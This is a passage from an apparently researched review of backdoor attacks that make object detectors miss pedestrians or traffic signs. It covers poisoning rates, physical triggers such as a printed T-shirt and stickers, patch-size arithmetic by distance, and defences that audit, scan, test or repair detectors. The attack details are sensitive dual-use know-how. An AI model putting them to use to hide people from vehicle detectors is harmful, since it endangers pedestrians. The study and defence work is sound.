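BadDet+ poisoned half of the images and reached an ASR above 92% on every detector. The COCO figures cover all 80 classes, and the paper doesn't report people separately. People make up about 30% of the annotated objects in COCO. If they make up the same share of the test objects, the ASR for people would still be about 90% on FCOS and 95% on Faster R-CNN even if every object the attack failed on was a person.

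Deleting boxes gave much more erratic results, from 4.2% to 97.4%. Morph, a 2024 attack that adds extra patched objects to training images, ranged from 13% to 64% on the same signs. Raising the poisoning rate improved the attacks that deleted boxes or set their size to zero on FCOS, but no rate brought them close to BadDet+. This is good evidence that an attacker who can only publish altered data, and doesn't know which detector the victim will train, can't count on hiding every kind of object.

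Dunnett and colleagues say in their appendix that disappearance attacks require manipulating the training, but their results for DINO contradict this. On traffic signs, deleting boxes produced an ASR of 94.4% and left DINO with a higher clean mAP than BadDet+ did.

On COCO, the same attack lowered DINO's clean mAP by 12 points, to 38.0%, but a general decline in detection can't be the main reason it missed 97.4% of patched objects. Its clean mAP was still slightly above that of a clean-trained Faster R-CNN, so it was finding many unpatched objects. Poor detection without the patch may have been a bigger problem for GLIP, a detector that looks for whatever objects a text prompt names. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports an ASR of 100% for every disappearance attack on GLIP, but warns that in many cases the detector may have been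 suppressing the target class whether or not the patch was there.

The comparison may also overstate the penalty's effect. Dunnett and colleagues trained BadDet+ by fine-tuning a detector that already worked well, at a tenth of the usual learning rate. They describe this procedure only for BadDet+ and say that their COCO experiments otherwise followed each detector's standard training recipe. If the attack that deleted boxes used the standard recipe, some of BadDet+'s advantage in clean mAP could come from its better starting point. A run with the same starting point and no penalty would separate the two effects, but they tested no penalty weight below 0.001.

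More importantly for pedestrians, these experiments tried to hide objects of any class, whereas Chan and colleagues hid only people. With altered data alone, they reached 80.0% on Faster R-CNN and COCO, about twice the 39.7% that deleting boxes achieved in the 2026 test. Hiding one class is probably easier because every poisoned example lowers the same "person" score. When the attack targets any class, the examples are spread over 80 classes, and the patch has to suppress whichever score is high.

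BadDet also used a larger patch than any in the 2026 test and defined ASR differently. Dunnett and colleagues infer from their results that a version of BadDet aimed at all classes would also be ineffective, but they didn't re-run the attack on people.

DETOUR provides some indirect evidence that a backdoor attack could, in principle, work largely through altered data. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything, but they train DETR with the ordinary detection loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, without a penalty like BadDet+'s. However, they choose new images to poison and new patch positions in every pass through the data, which the publisher of a fixed dataset can't do, and few victims would download a dataset in which 70% of the images contained the same mug.

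DETR and DINO both match each annotated object to a single prediction, so deleting an object's box from the training annotations may be enough to hide it. The claim that data poisoning is unreliable therefore offers little reassurance to a company that trains one of these transformer detectors on outside data. For Faster R-CNN, the claim is well supported when the attacker wants to hide any object, but nobody has refuted the 67% to 80% success rates that BadDet reports for hiding people.

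## Does the patch work on a real person in front of a camera?

The patch has worked on real people in video tests at distances of up to about 10 metres. Detectors trained on photographs of people in a particular T-shirt missed the wearer in nearly every frame that the researchers counted. Real stickers on road signs have had lower success rates, especially when the attacker trained the detector on digitally pasted squares.

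### What distance and movement do to a patch

The number of pixels that a worn patch covers depends on the camera and the distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width in metres / distance in metres

Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that it sees about 88 degrees from left to right. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. Shrinking it to a width of 416 pixels, a common input size for older versions of YOLO, makes everything in it 4.6 times narrower.

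| Distance | Height of a 1.7 m person (pixels) | Width of a 20 cm patch (pixels) | The same patch in a 416-pixel input | Width of a 50 cm shirt front (pixels) | The same shirt in a 416-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 | 20 | 4.3 | 50 | 10.8 |
| 20 m | 85 | 10 | 2.2 | 25 | 5.4 |
| 40 m | 42.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 2.7 |

At 40 metres, the patch is about one pixel wide in the smaller input, so it can show a colour but not a pattern. The person is only 9 pixels tall at that size, and the detector might well miss her with or without a patch. In the full image, the patch is 5 pixels wide, just above the 4-pixel minimum in BadDet+'s digital tests, and the person is 42 pixels tall. A detector working at that resolution could miss the patch but still detect the person.

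A flat patch also looks narrower as the person wearing it turns away from the camera. At 60 degrees it looks half as wide, and at 90 degrees it disappears. Someone crossing the road mostly shows her side to an approaching car, so a patch on her chest may be hard to see.

Cloth also folds, which hides some strips of the pattern and tilts others. Shade, low sun and the camera's exposure settings change the patch's brightness and colour, whereas an opaque square pasted into the images can have the same pixel values in every one. A bag strap, an arm or another pedestrian can cover part of the patch.

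Motion blur mainly harms small patches. A pedestrian walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 cm during a 1/50-second exposure, which smears the patch by 3 pixels at 10 metres. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the image shifts by about 7 pixels during the same exposure, whatever the distance. A patch 20 pixels wide would still be visible after that shift, but a 5-pixel patch would blend into its surroundings.

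*Detector Collapse* (2024) measured how angle and distance affect the attack, filming 100 consecutive frames in each region between 15 and 165 degrees and between 1 and 5 metres. When the attacker had trained the detector on one fixed pattern, success rates fell significantly as angle and distance changed. The study then used an image generator to add many variants of a basketball to the training images, and a real basketball activated the backdoor. That backdoor disrupts detection across the scene, so the result is better evidence about how to train for a physical trigger than about hiding one person.

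### The T-shirt videos

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on people, using as the trigger a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors and turned the footage into 502 training images, about 3% of the training set. They drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. Some of the others wore the same shirt in black or yellow, which trained the detector to respond to the blue and the bear together. Ma and colleagues then added 50 images taken in poor light or from farther away, and mixed all of them with the Pascal VOC photographs.

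The test used four detectors and 19 videos, about 11,800 frames in all, recorded with an iPhone 11 at 1080p. Nobody who wears the trigger shirt in these videos appears in the training images. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for each scene. It omits one video, in which the group walks away from the camera.

| Scene (number of videos) | Distance (m) | YOLOv3 (%) | YOLOv4 (%) | CenterNet (%) | CenterNet, later retrained by a user (%) | Faster R-CNN, altered data only (%) | Faster R-CNN, altered training too (%) |
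|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor room (3) | 1–2 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 89.2 |
| Corridor (1) | 0–5 | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 67.7 | 1.6 | 98.7 |
| Camera circling the wearer (1) | 0–1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 3.8 | 97.4 |
| Open outdoor area (5) | 0–7 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 70.8 | 5.3 | 95.0 |
| Car-park entrance (3) | 0–8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 58.4 | 100 |
| Basketball court (3) | 1–10 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 67.1 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
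| Crowded cafeteria (2) | under 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported | not reported | 100 |

Altered data alone brought the ASR to 100% or close to it in most videos for the three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet. The bystanders in the cafeteria didn't know about the experiment. The basketball court had more than ten people in view, and Ma and colleagues say the detectors still found the other people and objects there, but the researchers don't give a count. On clean VOC images, average precision for "person" changed by about one point or less on every detector.

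The backdoor was fairly specific. It worked on different wearers, and even with the shirt on backwards, as long as the bear was visible. The detectors still found people wearing the same design in colours that had not appeared in training. With three other blue shirts with different pictures, they missed the wearer in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to the lack of such shirts in the training data, and expect adding some to lower it.

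### How the frames were counted

Ma and colleagues define the ASR as the share of tested frames in which the wearer evades detection, meaning that no box overlaps the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. They state no confidence threshold. At 60 frames a second, 11,800 frames last a little over three minutes, so the number of attack videos, 18, is a better measure of the sample size than the number of frames.

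The tested frames also seem to exclude those in which the bear is out of sight. In one video, the camera moves from behind the wearer to the front, and in another the wearer turns a full circle. Ma and colleagues say the detectors found the person whenever the bear was hidden, yet they report an ASR of 100% for CenterNet on both videos. Both can be true only if the ASR leaves out the frames without a visible bear. They treated the video of the group walking away the same way. YOLO and CenterNet missed the wearer in about 0.75% of that video's frames, and the results table marks it as not applicable.

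Leaving out those frames makes sense for measuring how well the detector responds to the trigger. But an estimate of how often a person in this shirt would go undetected has to include the times when she turns her back, which would lower the figure.

There is also no result for a clean-trained detector on these videos, but the poisoned Faster R-CNN provides an informal control. Without altered training, it missed the wearer in only 4.2% of frames on average, excluding two of the car-park videos. So the shirt and the filming conditions alone usually did not hide the wearer. In those two videos, where people walk up a dark ramp, its ASR was 89.2% and 80.8%. Either the backdoor worked only there, or the darkness made the wearer hard to detect. Running a clean-trained detector on the two videos would show which.

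This group's papers also provide less evidence than their number suggests. *TransCAB* (2022), an earlier paper on T-shirt triggers, released about 11,350 frames, so the two studies probably share much of their footage. *TransCAB* keeps the annotations of its poisoned images correct, and according to Ma and colleagues, randomly resizing the images twice easily defeats this version of the attack.

### When altered photographs were not enough

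The average attack success rate (ASR) against Faster R-CNN over 16 videos was 14.3% when the attacker only altered the training data and 94.0% when the attacker also controlled the training. The poisoned images were the same in both cases.

Ma and colleagues blame Faster R-CNN's region proposal stage. For each image, this stage trains on 256 sampled candidates, with the background examples drawn at random. If 12 of 20,000 candidates cover the wearer, on average at most 12 × 256 / 20,000 = 0.15 of them enter the sample. The detector would then train on the wearer as background only about once in every six or seven passes over the image.

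To overcome this, they made the proposal stage treat candidates over the wearer as background examples, and added a loss that pulls the network's features for the wearer towards those for a plain grey block. This supports Dunnett and colleagues' view that altered data is an unreliable way to attack Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues reported 67% to 80% for people, but they poisoned 20% of the images, and that higher poisoning rate probably explains much of the difference.

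The attack also weakened when Ma and colleagues trained the backdoored CenterNet further to recognise elephants and stop signs, using the original VOC images, extra COCO photographs and no new poison. The average ASR fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. ASR remained at 100% in the four videos filmed within 2 metres, but averaged 71% in the twelve whose maximum distance was between 5 and 10 metres. In one outdoor video it was 52.6%. A company that adapts a downloaded detector in this way would weaken the backdoor at longer distances without removing it.

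The 50 training images that Ma and colleagues added also raised YOLOv3's average ASR from 85.9% to 97.9% on the same videos. Before the addition, the ASR was as low as 58.2% in one of the basketball-court videos; afterwards it was 100% on the court. If the team chose the extra images because of where the first version had failed, the 97.9% partly reflects that choice, and an attacker who can't film the place in advance should expect a lower ASR.

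### Stickers on real traffic signs

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical about digital training. They found that pasting triggers into training images is effective against classifiers but does not lead to effective real-world attacks on detectors. They reported that their alternative, Morphing, was "remarkably successful". Morphing, which Dunnett and colleagues call Morph, adds objects with photographed triggers to the training images.

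Doan and colleagues tested traffic signs and vehicles, and released 44 videos with over 32,000 frames. For the signs, they mounted a phone on a car's dashboard and drove past at 30 to 80 km/h, filming from 10 to 60 metres away at 3,840 × 2,160 resolution. The triggers included Post-it notes and flower stickers. For the vehicles, a drone filmed cars from 20 metres above. The team's demonstration page shows that stop, give-way and speed-limit signs, among others, disappear when they carry the trigger.

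Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on Mapillary street photographs with digital blue squares added, then tested them on the real signs from this work. The table compares disappearance ASRs for digital and real stickers, averaged over fixed positions on the sign.

| Detector | BadDet+: digital / real (%) | Deleted boxes: digital / real (%) | Morph: digital / real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 / 59.6 | 59.0 / 14.5 | 13.2 / 15.2 |
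| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 / 62.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 12.9 / 7.7 |
| DINO | 97.8 / 85.2 | 94.4 / 70.3 | 64.3 / 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 / 65.6 | 65.1 / 35.5 | 54.4 / 50.7 |

BadDet+'s success rate fell by between 13 and 34 points on the real stickers, though Dunnett and colleagues still call the attack "consistently effective". A 60% success rate is high enough to be dangerous, but the detectors other than DINO still found roughly a third or more of the signs that the attack was meant to hide.

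Almost all of the 62.0% miss rate for BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN must come from the backdoor. The Faster R-CNN trained with deleted boxes, whose backdoor had failed, missed only 0.5% of the real signs with stickers, so the stickers don't cover enough of a sign to hide it, and the photographs aren't unusually hard for that architecture.

Training with the square at random positions on the sign raised the real-world results of three of the detectors by only 1 to 3 points and lowered DINO's by 8. Varying the position alone evidently doesn't prepare a detector for all the differences between a pasted square and a photographed sticker.

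In Dunnett and colleagues' re-test, Morph's ASR changed little between digital and real stickers on FCOS and YOLOv5, as one would hope from a method built around photographs of real triggers, but it was low on two detectors even with digital stickers. These figures seem to contradict the success Doan and colleagues claim for Morph. However, Dunnett and colleagues had adapted the attack to hide signs of any class, and they point out that it needs sparse scenes with room for the added objects. Their re-test shows that Morph works poorly in this adapted form, but it doesn't show how well the original hides the specific signs it was designed for.

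### Why the shirt did better than the sticker

The two sets of findings are compatible, and the training images probably account for much of the difference. Doan and colleagues' warning is about digitally pasted triggers. Ma and colleagues photographed people wearing the shirt, so their training images already contained folds, shadows and changes of angle. The gain from 50 more photographs and the basketball experiment in *Detector Collapse* both suggest that such variety matters. However, none of these studies compared a detector trained on pasted shirts with one of the same design trained on photographed shirts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

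The shirt is also a much bigger trigger. The longest distance in the T-shirt videos was 10 metres, which was the shortest in the sign videos. At that distance, a 50 cm shirt front looks more than six times as wide as a standard 7.6 cm Post-it note. Doan and colleagues' camera, used for the sign videos, recorded twice as many pixels across, so the ratio in pixels would be closer to three to one if the two cameras had the same field of view. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a Post-it note is 15 pixels wide at 10 metres and 2.5 pixels wide at 60 metres.

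Ma and colleagues also had an easier task, because they hid only one class, "person", instead of signs of every class. The T-shirt figures apparently also omit frames where the trigger isn't visible.

BadDet+ complicates the explanation based on training images. Its detectors were trained with only digital squares as triggers, yet they missed 60% to 85% of the signs with real stickers. An attacker who controls the training apparently doesn't need photographs of the real trigger, though the attack is somewhat less reliable without them. But a traffic sign is flat, rigid and turned toward the road, so the same digital training might work less well for a patch on a jacket.

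Neither the T-shirt videos nor the sign videos give a success rate for a pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead of a moving car. The T-shirt videos stop at 10 metres, less than half of the 22 metres that Feifel and colleagues estimate for emergency braking from 30 km/h, and the people filming were not driving. The sign videos cover the right distances and speeds, but they test signs rather than pedestrians.

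### Other ways to make a trigger survive

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, tried to build physical variation into the training. They scaled the trigger with the object to imitate distance, and trained the detector on the simulated physical disturbances that most weakened detection. They report that the attack worked in digital, simulated and real scenes, and that it withstood rotation of the object. Ma and colleagues, whose study is the closest to this one, object that the real-world videos mostly show a single person and that the paper presents only selected frames. The method also requires control of the training, so the results don't show that altering the data alone would work on the street.

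A 2023 study of pedestrian detectors used moiré patterns as the trigger. These are the broad bands that appear when a camera photographs fine stripes whose spacing in the image is close to that of the pixels. Such a trigger would depend heavily on distance. With the 1,000-pixel camera, stripes 1.1 cm apart are 1.1 pixels apart at 10 metres and would produce bands about 11 pixels wide. At 9 metres, the bands would be half as wide. At other distances, or if the lens blurred the stripes, there might be no bands, so a detector would need training images with many versions of the pattern.

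*CIS-BA* (2025) uses the relations between objects in a scene as its trigger, instead of a pattern on one of them. Such a relation can span far more of the image than a patch, so it might remain recognisable at distances where a patch has shrunk to a few pixels. However, the attacker would have to arrange several objects in the camera's view.

### Thermal cameras, lidar and fusion

Thermal cameras record heat, so the trigger has to differ in temperature from its surroundings. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on thermal detectors at a traffic intersection and in a car park. Their highest ASR in these physical tests was 98.38%.

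A printed pattern hardly changes the shape that a lidar's laser pulses trace out, so the trigger for a lidar detector usually has to be a solid object. Ma and colleagues credit a 2022 study with the first disappearance attack on a lidar detector. *Mirage* (2026) instead makes the detector report a pedestrian beside the trigger as a car. Researchers have also extended backdoors to detectors that fuse camera and lidar data. A printed shirt affects only the camera data, and the lidar still returns points from the wearer's body. But an attacker who controls the training could teach the fused network to ignore those points whenever the camera picks up the shirt. The success rates for shirts and stickers come from tests with cameras alone, so they don't measure how often this would work.

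## Can a poisoned detector be found or repaired?

A defender can audit the labels before training, scan the finished detector, test the images it receives in use, or retrain it to remove the backdoor. A company that buys a trained detector can audit the labels only if the supplier hands over the training data. None of these methods fully stops attacks that hide pedestrians. ODPure, which cleans each image before detection, has the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) measured on people after a defence, but the detectors still missed 19% to 28% of people with a patch.

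### Auditing the labels before training

If an attacker deletes Ana's box, she is still visible in the photograph, so anyone who compares it with its labels can notice that her box is missing. Checking every image by hand is slow, so an auditor could first run a second detector, trained on data from another source, on every training image. The auditor then keeps each confident "person" box that matches no annotation and asks a human annotator whether it shows a person.

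Suppose a training set has 10,000 images with 30,000 visible people, and an attacker has deleted the boxes around 500 of them. The original annotators overlooked another 600. A second detector with a recall of 90% and 0.2 false boxes per image would flag 450 of the people whose boxes the attacker deleted, 540 of the overlooked people, and 2,000 places with nobody in them. At five seconds per box, an annotator could check all 2,990 in about four hours. The 450 people whose boxes the attacker deleted would all carry the same patch, while the overlooked people would have little in common.

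The second detector must not have the same backdoor. The auditor must also match each annotation to at most one detected person. Otherwise, when Ben stands close to Ana, his box could make her look labelled too. This audit can't find a clean-label attack, because every visible person still has a correct box.

Restoring the missing boxes should work better than deleting the images that lack them. Suppose there are 500 poisoned images, each with one patched person, and the auditor finds 450 of them. If the auditor deletes those 450, the remaining 50 all train the detector to treat the patch as a sign of background. If the auditor restores their boxes instead, 90% of the patched people are labeled "person", so the log loss on patched people is smallest at a score of 0.9, well above a confidence threshold of 0.5.

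The measured evidence on label audits comes from image classification. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, from October 2026, tests audits against FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. FLIP changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the audits represents each image as a list of numbers, finds the 20 images with the most similar lists, and counts how many have a different label. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" should stand out because most of the similar images are labelled "dog".

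How well this worked depended on where the features came from. The paper measures it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without those labels. The poisoned network had fit the false labels, so its features no longer separated the mislabelled dogs from the cats. For the same reason, an auditor of pedestrian data should avoid using features from a second detector trained on the suspect dataset.

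A related audit compares each image with the average features of every class. The researchers deleted the roughly 6% of images that looked most suspicious and retrained the classifier. The ASR fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for the truck-to-deer attack, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for the dog-to-cat attack. Even a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, so the backdoor accounts for most, but not all, of the remaining 24.3%.

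A higher AUROC did not guarantee a safer classifier. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.951 for the class-average audit. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the retrained classifier had an ASR of 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average audit. AUROC reflects the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the top-ranked images.

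These results may not carry over to missing pedestrian boxes. A deleted box leaves no false class to compare with the image, and an annotator can restore it without discarding anything. The paper also notes that DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 well, so the audit might be less effective on unfamiliar images.

### Scanning the finished detector

A buyer who has only the detector can try to reconstruct the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Django* (2023), do this with access to the detector's weights and ten clean images of each class. The scanner places an adjustable patch on the images:

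φ(x) = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here x is the image, p is the patch's pattern, and m is a mask that sets where and how strongly the patch shows. The scanner repeatedly adjusts m and p to minimise

L(detector's output on φ(x), target) + β × (size of m)

The loss L is small when the detector gives the target answer, and β penalises large patches. For a disappearance attack, the target is "background". A big enough patch can hide a person from any detector, so the scanner flags the detector only if an unusually small patch can do this.

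The simple version of this search often fails on detectors because it averages the loss over all the candidate boxes around an object. Suppose 84 candidates surround Ana, and 83 of them already have a background probability of 0.99. The last has a probability of only 0.05, so the detector still reports her. The average log loss is 0.046, which makes the patch look successful even though it failed to hide her. Shen and colleagues saw this in a Faster R-CNN with a disappearance backdoor, where the average loss fell below 0.1 but the reconstructed patch had an ASR of 0%. In another detector, 85% of the boxes around the object had high background scores even without the trigger.

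Django therefore gives each box its own weight:

box loss = −IoU × G(q^γ; μ, σ) × log q

IoU is the box's overlap with the true object, q is the box's current probability for the target class, and γ is a fixed exponent. G is a bell-shaped curve with centre μ and width σ, both of which the search adjusts as it runs. The curve gives more and more weight to boxes that the patch has nearly changed, and later gives less weight to those it has already changed.

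Trying every pair of true class and target class would be slow, since COCO has 6,320 pairs even without background. Django first runs the detector on clean images to see which wrong classes often appear among the top five for each box, because a backdoor can slightly shift these predictions even without its trigger. This cut the COCO pairs to about 93 on average, and the correct pair remained among them for more than 88% of backdoored detectors.

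Shen and colleagues tested a scanning method on 168 detectors from TrojAI, a US government benchmark for finding backdoors. About half of the detectors were backdoored. The method's average AUROC was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for earlier methods, and a scan took from about 4 minutes for DETR to 35 minutes for Faster R-CNN. The results combine disappearance and misclassification attacks across synthetic traffic signs, aerial photographs and COCO objects, with no separate figure for people hidden from the detector. Shen and colleagues also limit their claims to fixed polygon patches, which are very different from a shirt that folds.

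Even a good scanner can raise more false alarms than true ones if backdoors are rare. On COCO, Django found 88.9% of backdoored detectors, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored detectors, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If 10 of 1,000 detectors had a backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 28 clean ones. An alarm therefore gives a buyer a reason to investigate.

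ODSCAN (2024), by several of the same researchers, also reconstructs triggers. According to Wang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, it narrows the search by assuming that a trigger acts locally and changes one class into another. In their tests, it classified every detector as clean, including all 216 backdoored ones. But those backdoors affected every object in the scene, which ODSCAN wasn't designed for, and some used patterned triggers, whereas ODSCAN searches for plain colours. They measured an AUROC of 0.58 on another set of detectors, some of them backdoored with BadDet's single-object attacks.

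That method, DistScan (August 2026), doesn't look for a trigger. It uses the shift in predicted classes that a backdoor can cause on clean images. The auditor records the class of every candidate box that scores at least 0.0005, before non-maximum suppression, and compares each class's share of these predictions with its share of the training annotations. DistScan measures the difference between the two sets of shares, P and Q, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

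JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Suppose people make up 30% of the training annotations and all other classes together make up 70%. If people account for only 10% of the detector's predictions, the divergence is 0.032. If they account for 24%, it is 0.002, which might be no larger than the ordinary variation between clean detectors. The auditor flags a detector when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

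DistScan's average accuracy on 288 detectors was 96.99%. For an attack that hides every object in the scene, accuracy ranged from 94.4% to 100%. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same detectors they were testing, so an auditor who has to set the threshold in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tested DistScan on another 360 detectors, covering BadDet's phantom-object, misclassification and disappearance attacks and two more architectures, and the mean AUROC was 0.87. They found that a disappearance backdoor lowers its target class's share of the predictions even on clean images, so DistScan may well detect backdoors that hide pedestrians, but the 0.87 is an average over different attacks and doesn't show how well it detects this one.

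DistScan is sensitive to its settings. On Faster R-CNN, it uses cropped pictures of single objects, because full photographs reduced its accuracy on VOC from 96.3% to 67.6%. On COCO, raising the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. The auditor must also know how many objects of each class were in the training data and have access to predictions that many finished products don't output.

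### Testing images while the detector runs

When a patch creates a phantom pedestrian, the detector outputs a box, and a defender can check whether the image inside it looks like a person. When the patch hides a real pedestrian, there may be no box to check. If that pedestrian is the only one in view, the detector outputs an empty list, as it would for an empty street. A run-time test therefore has to keep low-scoring boxes that the detector would normally discard, or change the image and check whether the detector then finds a person.

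BadDet (Chan et al., 2022) proposes Detector Cleanse, which blends the contents of each predicted box with 100 samples taken from clean objects, one at a time. For each blend, it computes the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. It then averages the 100 values.

A trigger that creates a phantom person tends to keep the "person" probability high no matter what is blended in, so the average entropy is unusually low. A trigger that makes a person disappear weakens the evidence for "person", which spreads the probability over more classes and raises the entropy. Detector Cleanse flags an image if any box's average entropy is outside m ± Δ, where m is the typical value for clean objects.

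Chan and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN, using 500 clean VOC images and 500 with the trigger. For hidden people, they report an accuracy of 87.3% at the middle setting, with a miss rate of 7.7% and a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. These three figures add up to 100%, so the two error rates appear to be shares of all 1,000 images. As shares of the 500 images of each kind, they would be twice as high:

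| Δ | Accuracy (%) | Poisoned images missed, as reported (%) | Clean images flagged, as reported (%) | Share of poisoned images missed (%) | Share of clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.30 | 87.3 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.35 | 88.6 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |

Some of the missed images may be harmless. Chan and colleagues attribute the misses to patches that failed to lower the person's score, so the detector might still have reported the person.

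The false alarms would be a serious problem on the road. At 30 frames a second, a 10% rate means three false alarms a second, and crowded scenes would cause more. The middle setting accepts boxes within about two standard deviations of the typical entropy. If the entropy of clean boxes is normally distributed, about 4.6% of them fall outside that range. An image with two independent boxes would then set off a false alarm 9% of the time, and one with ten boxes about 38% of the time.

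If the system discards boxes that score below 0.5, Detector Cleanse also has nothing to examine where the person vanished.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which checks an image for a trigger by changing its background and foreground and measuring how much the objects' confidence scores vary. The paper found that images with a trigger give unusually consistent results when the background changes, while clean images are more consistent when the foreground changes. TRACE needs only the detector's output. The paper reports a 30% improvement in AUROC over earlier defences, but this relative figure doesn't show how many hidden pedestrians TRACE would catch.

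ODPure (September 2026) tries to recover the missing detections. Zeng and colleagues make 45 damaged versions of each image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A generative image model then restores each version. The model tends to rebuild ordinary objects but not the trigger, whose pattern the damage has broken up. The detector runs on all 45 restored images, and ODPure groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. It keeps a group only if it contains about ten or more boxes, and reports the highest-scoring box in it.

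This rule suits disappearance attacks because the trigger doesn't have to fail in every restored image. If Ana is detected in 12 of the 45 images, those detections can form a group and return her to the output.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on backdoors that hide people, using BadDet's chessboard patch:

| Dataset | Detector | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOv5 | 96.5 | 20.8 |
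| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 69.3 | 18.9 |
| COCO | YOLOv5 | 99.9 | 25.4 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 | 28.0 |

With the same defence, the ASR for phantom people fell to 0%. The detectors missed considerably more people with some other triggers than with the chessboard. Mean average precision (mAP) changed little or rose, but Zeng and colleagues don't report recall for people on clean images.

The restoration step is essential. Without it, YOLOv5 still missed 88.2% of patched people on VOC and 94.5% on COCO. ODPure is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time, and one second of video at 30 frames a second would take seven and a half minutes to process. Zeng and colleagues suggest using faster image models, and recommend the current version for offline safety audits and similar work. A company could run it on recorded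 footage and look for people the detector finds only after the cleaning.

### Repairing the weights

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the detector further on clean images, but this may not be enough. In the toy model, where a person's logit is a + w × patch, clean images have no effect on w, so fine-tuning leaves w strongly negative. In a real network, fine-tuning on clean images can change the weights that respond to the patch, but it doesn't specifically train the detector to find patched people.

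Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on the clean VOC training set. On VOC test images, Faster R-CNN still missed 63.0% of patched people and YOLOv3 missed 50.9%. Before fine-tuning, the ASRs on COCO were 80.0% and 57.4%, but the test images differ, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed. Misclassification backdoors had ASRs of only 14% to 18% after the same treatment. Chan and colleagues think these ASRs are lower because some classes look different in the two datasets, whereas the disappearance trigger only has to cancel the features of a person.

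Dunnett and colleagues tried to repair detectors with the BadDet+ backdoor by fine-tuning them on only 50 to 100 clean images. The attack success rate mostly stayed above 40%. This many images is a realistic amount of data for a small buyer, but the result doesn't show how well fine-tuning on thousands of images would work against BadDet+.

Training on correctly labelled images of people wearing the trigger patch would repair the toy model much faster. With a at 3 and w at −6, such a person scores 0.05 when the target is 1, so each example pushes w strongly upwards. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but if a scanner such as Django reconstructed it successfully, the defender could in principle use the reconstruction to make these images.

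Another option is to reset the part of the network that holds the backdoor. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) does this for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which the proposal stage and the classifier both score each candidate region. If a backdoor affects only the classifier, the proposal stage may still mark a pedestrian as an object while the classifier labels the same region background. Zhang measures the difference between the two scores for each region, drops negligible differences and averages the rest. Backdoored detectors averaged 0.61 to 0.72 on images with the trigger. Clean-trained detectors averaged 0.46 to 0.55, and Zhang set the threshold at 0.58.

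The repair resets the most inconsistent module to random weights, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images with random flips and colour changes. Resetting the module removes a backdoor only if the backdoor is mainly in that module. The published procedure for measuring inconsistency also uses images with the trigger, which a buyer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

Zhang attacked four two-stage detectors with zero-size boxes on COCO and compared the repair with plain fine-tuning. The table gives mAP over all classes:

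| Detector | Patched images: before / fine-tuned / reset (%) | Clean images: before / fine-tuned / reset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 / 14.9 / 28.5 | 33.7 / 28.1 / 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 9.5 / 14.9 / 29.1 | 36.7 / 30.8 / 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 / 16.4 / 30.1 | 37.3 / 31.3 / 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 / 17.1 / 31.8 | 38.4 / 32.3 / 31.8 |

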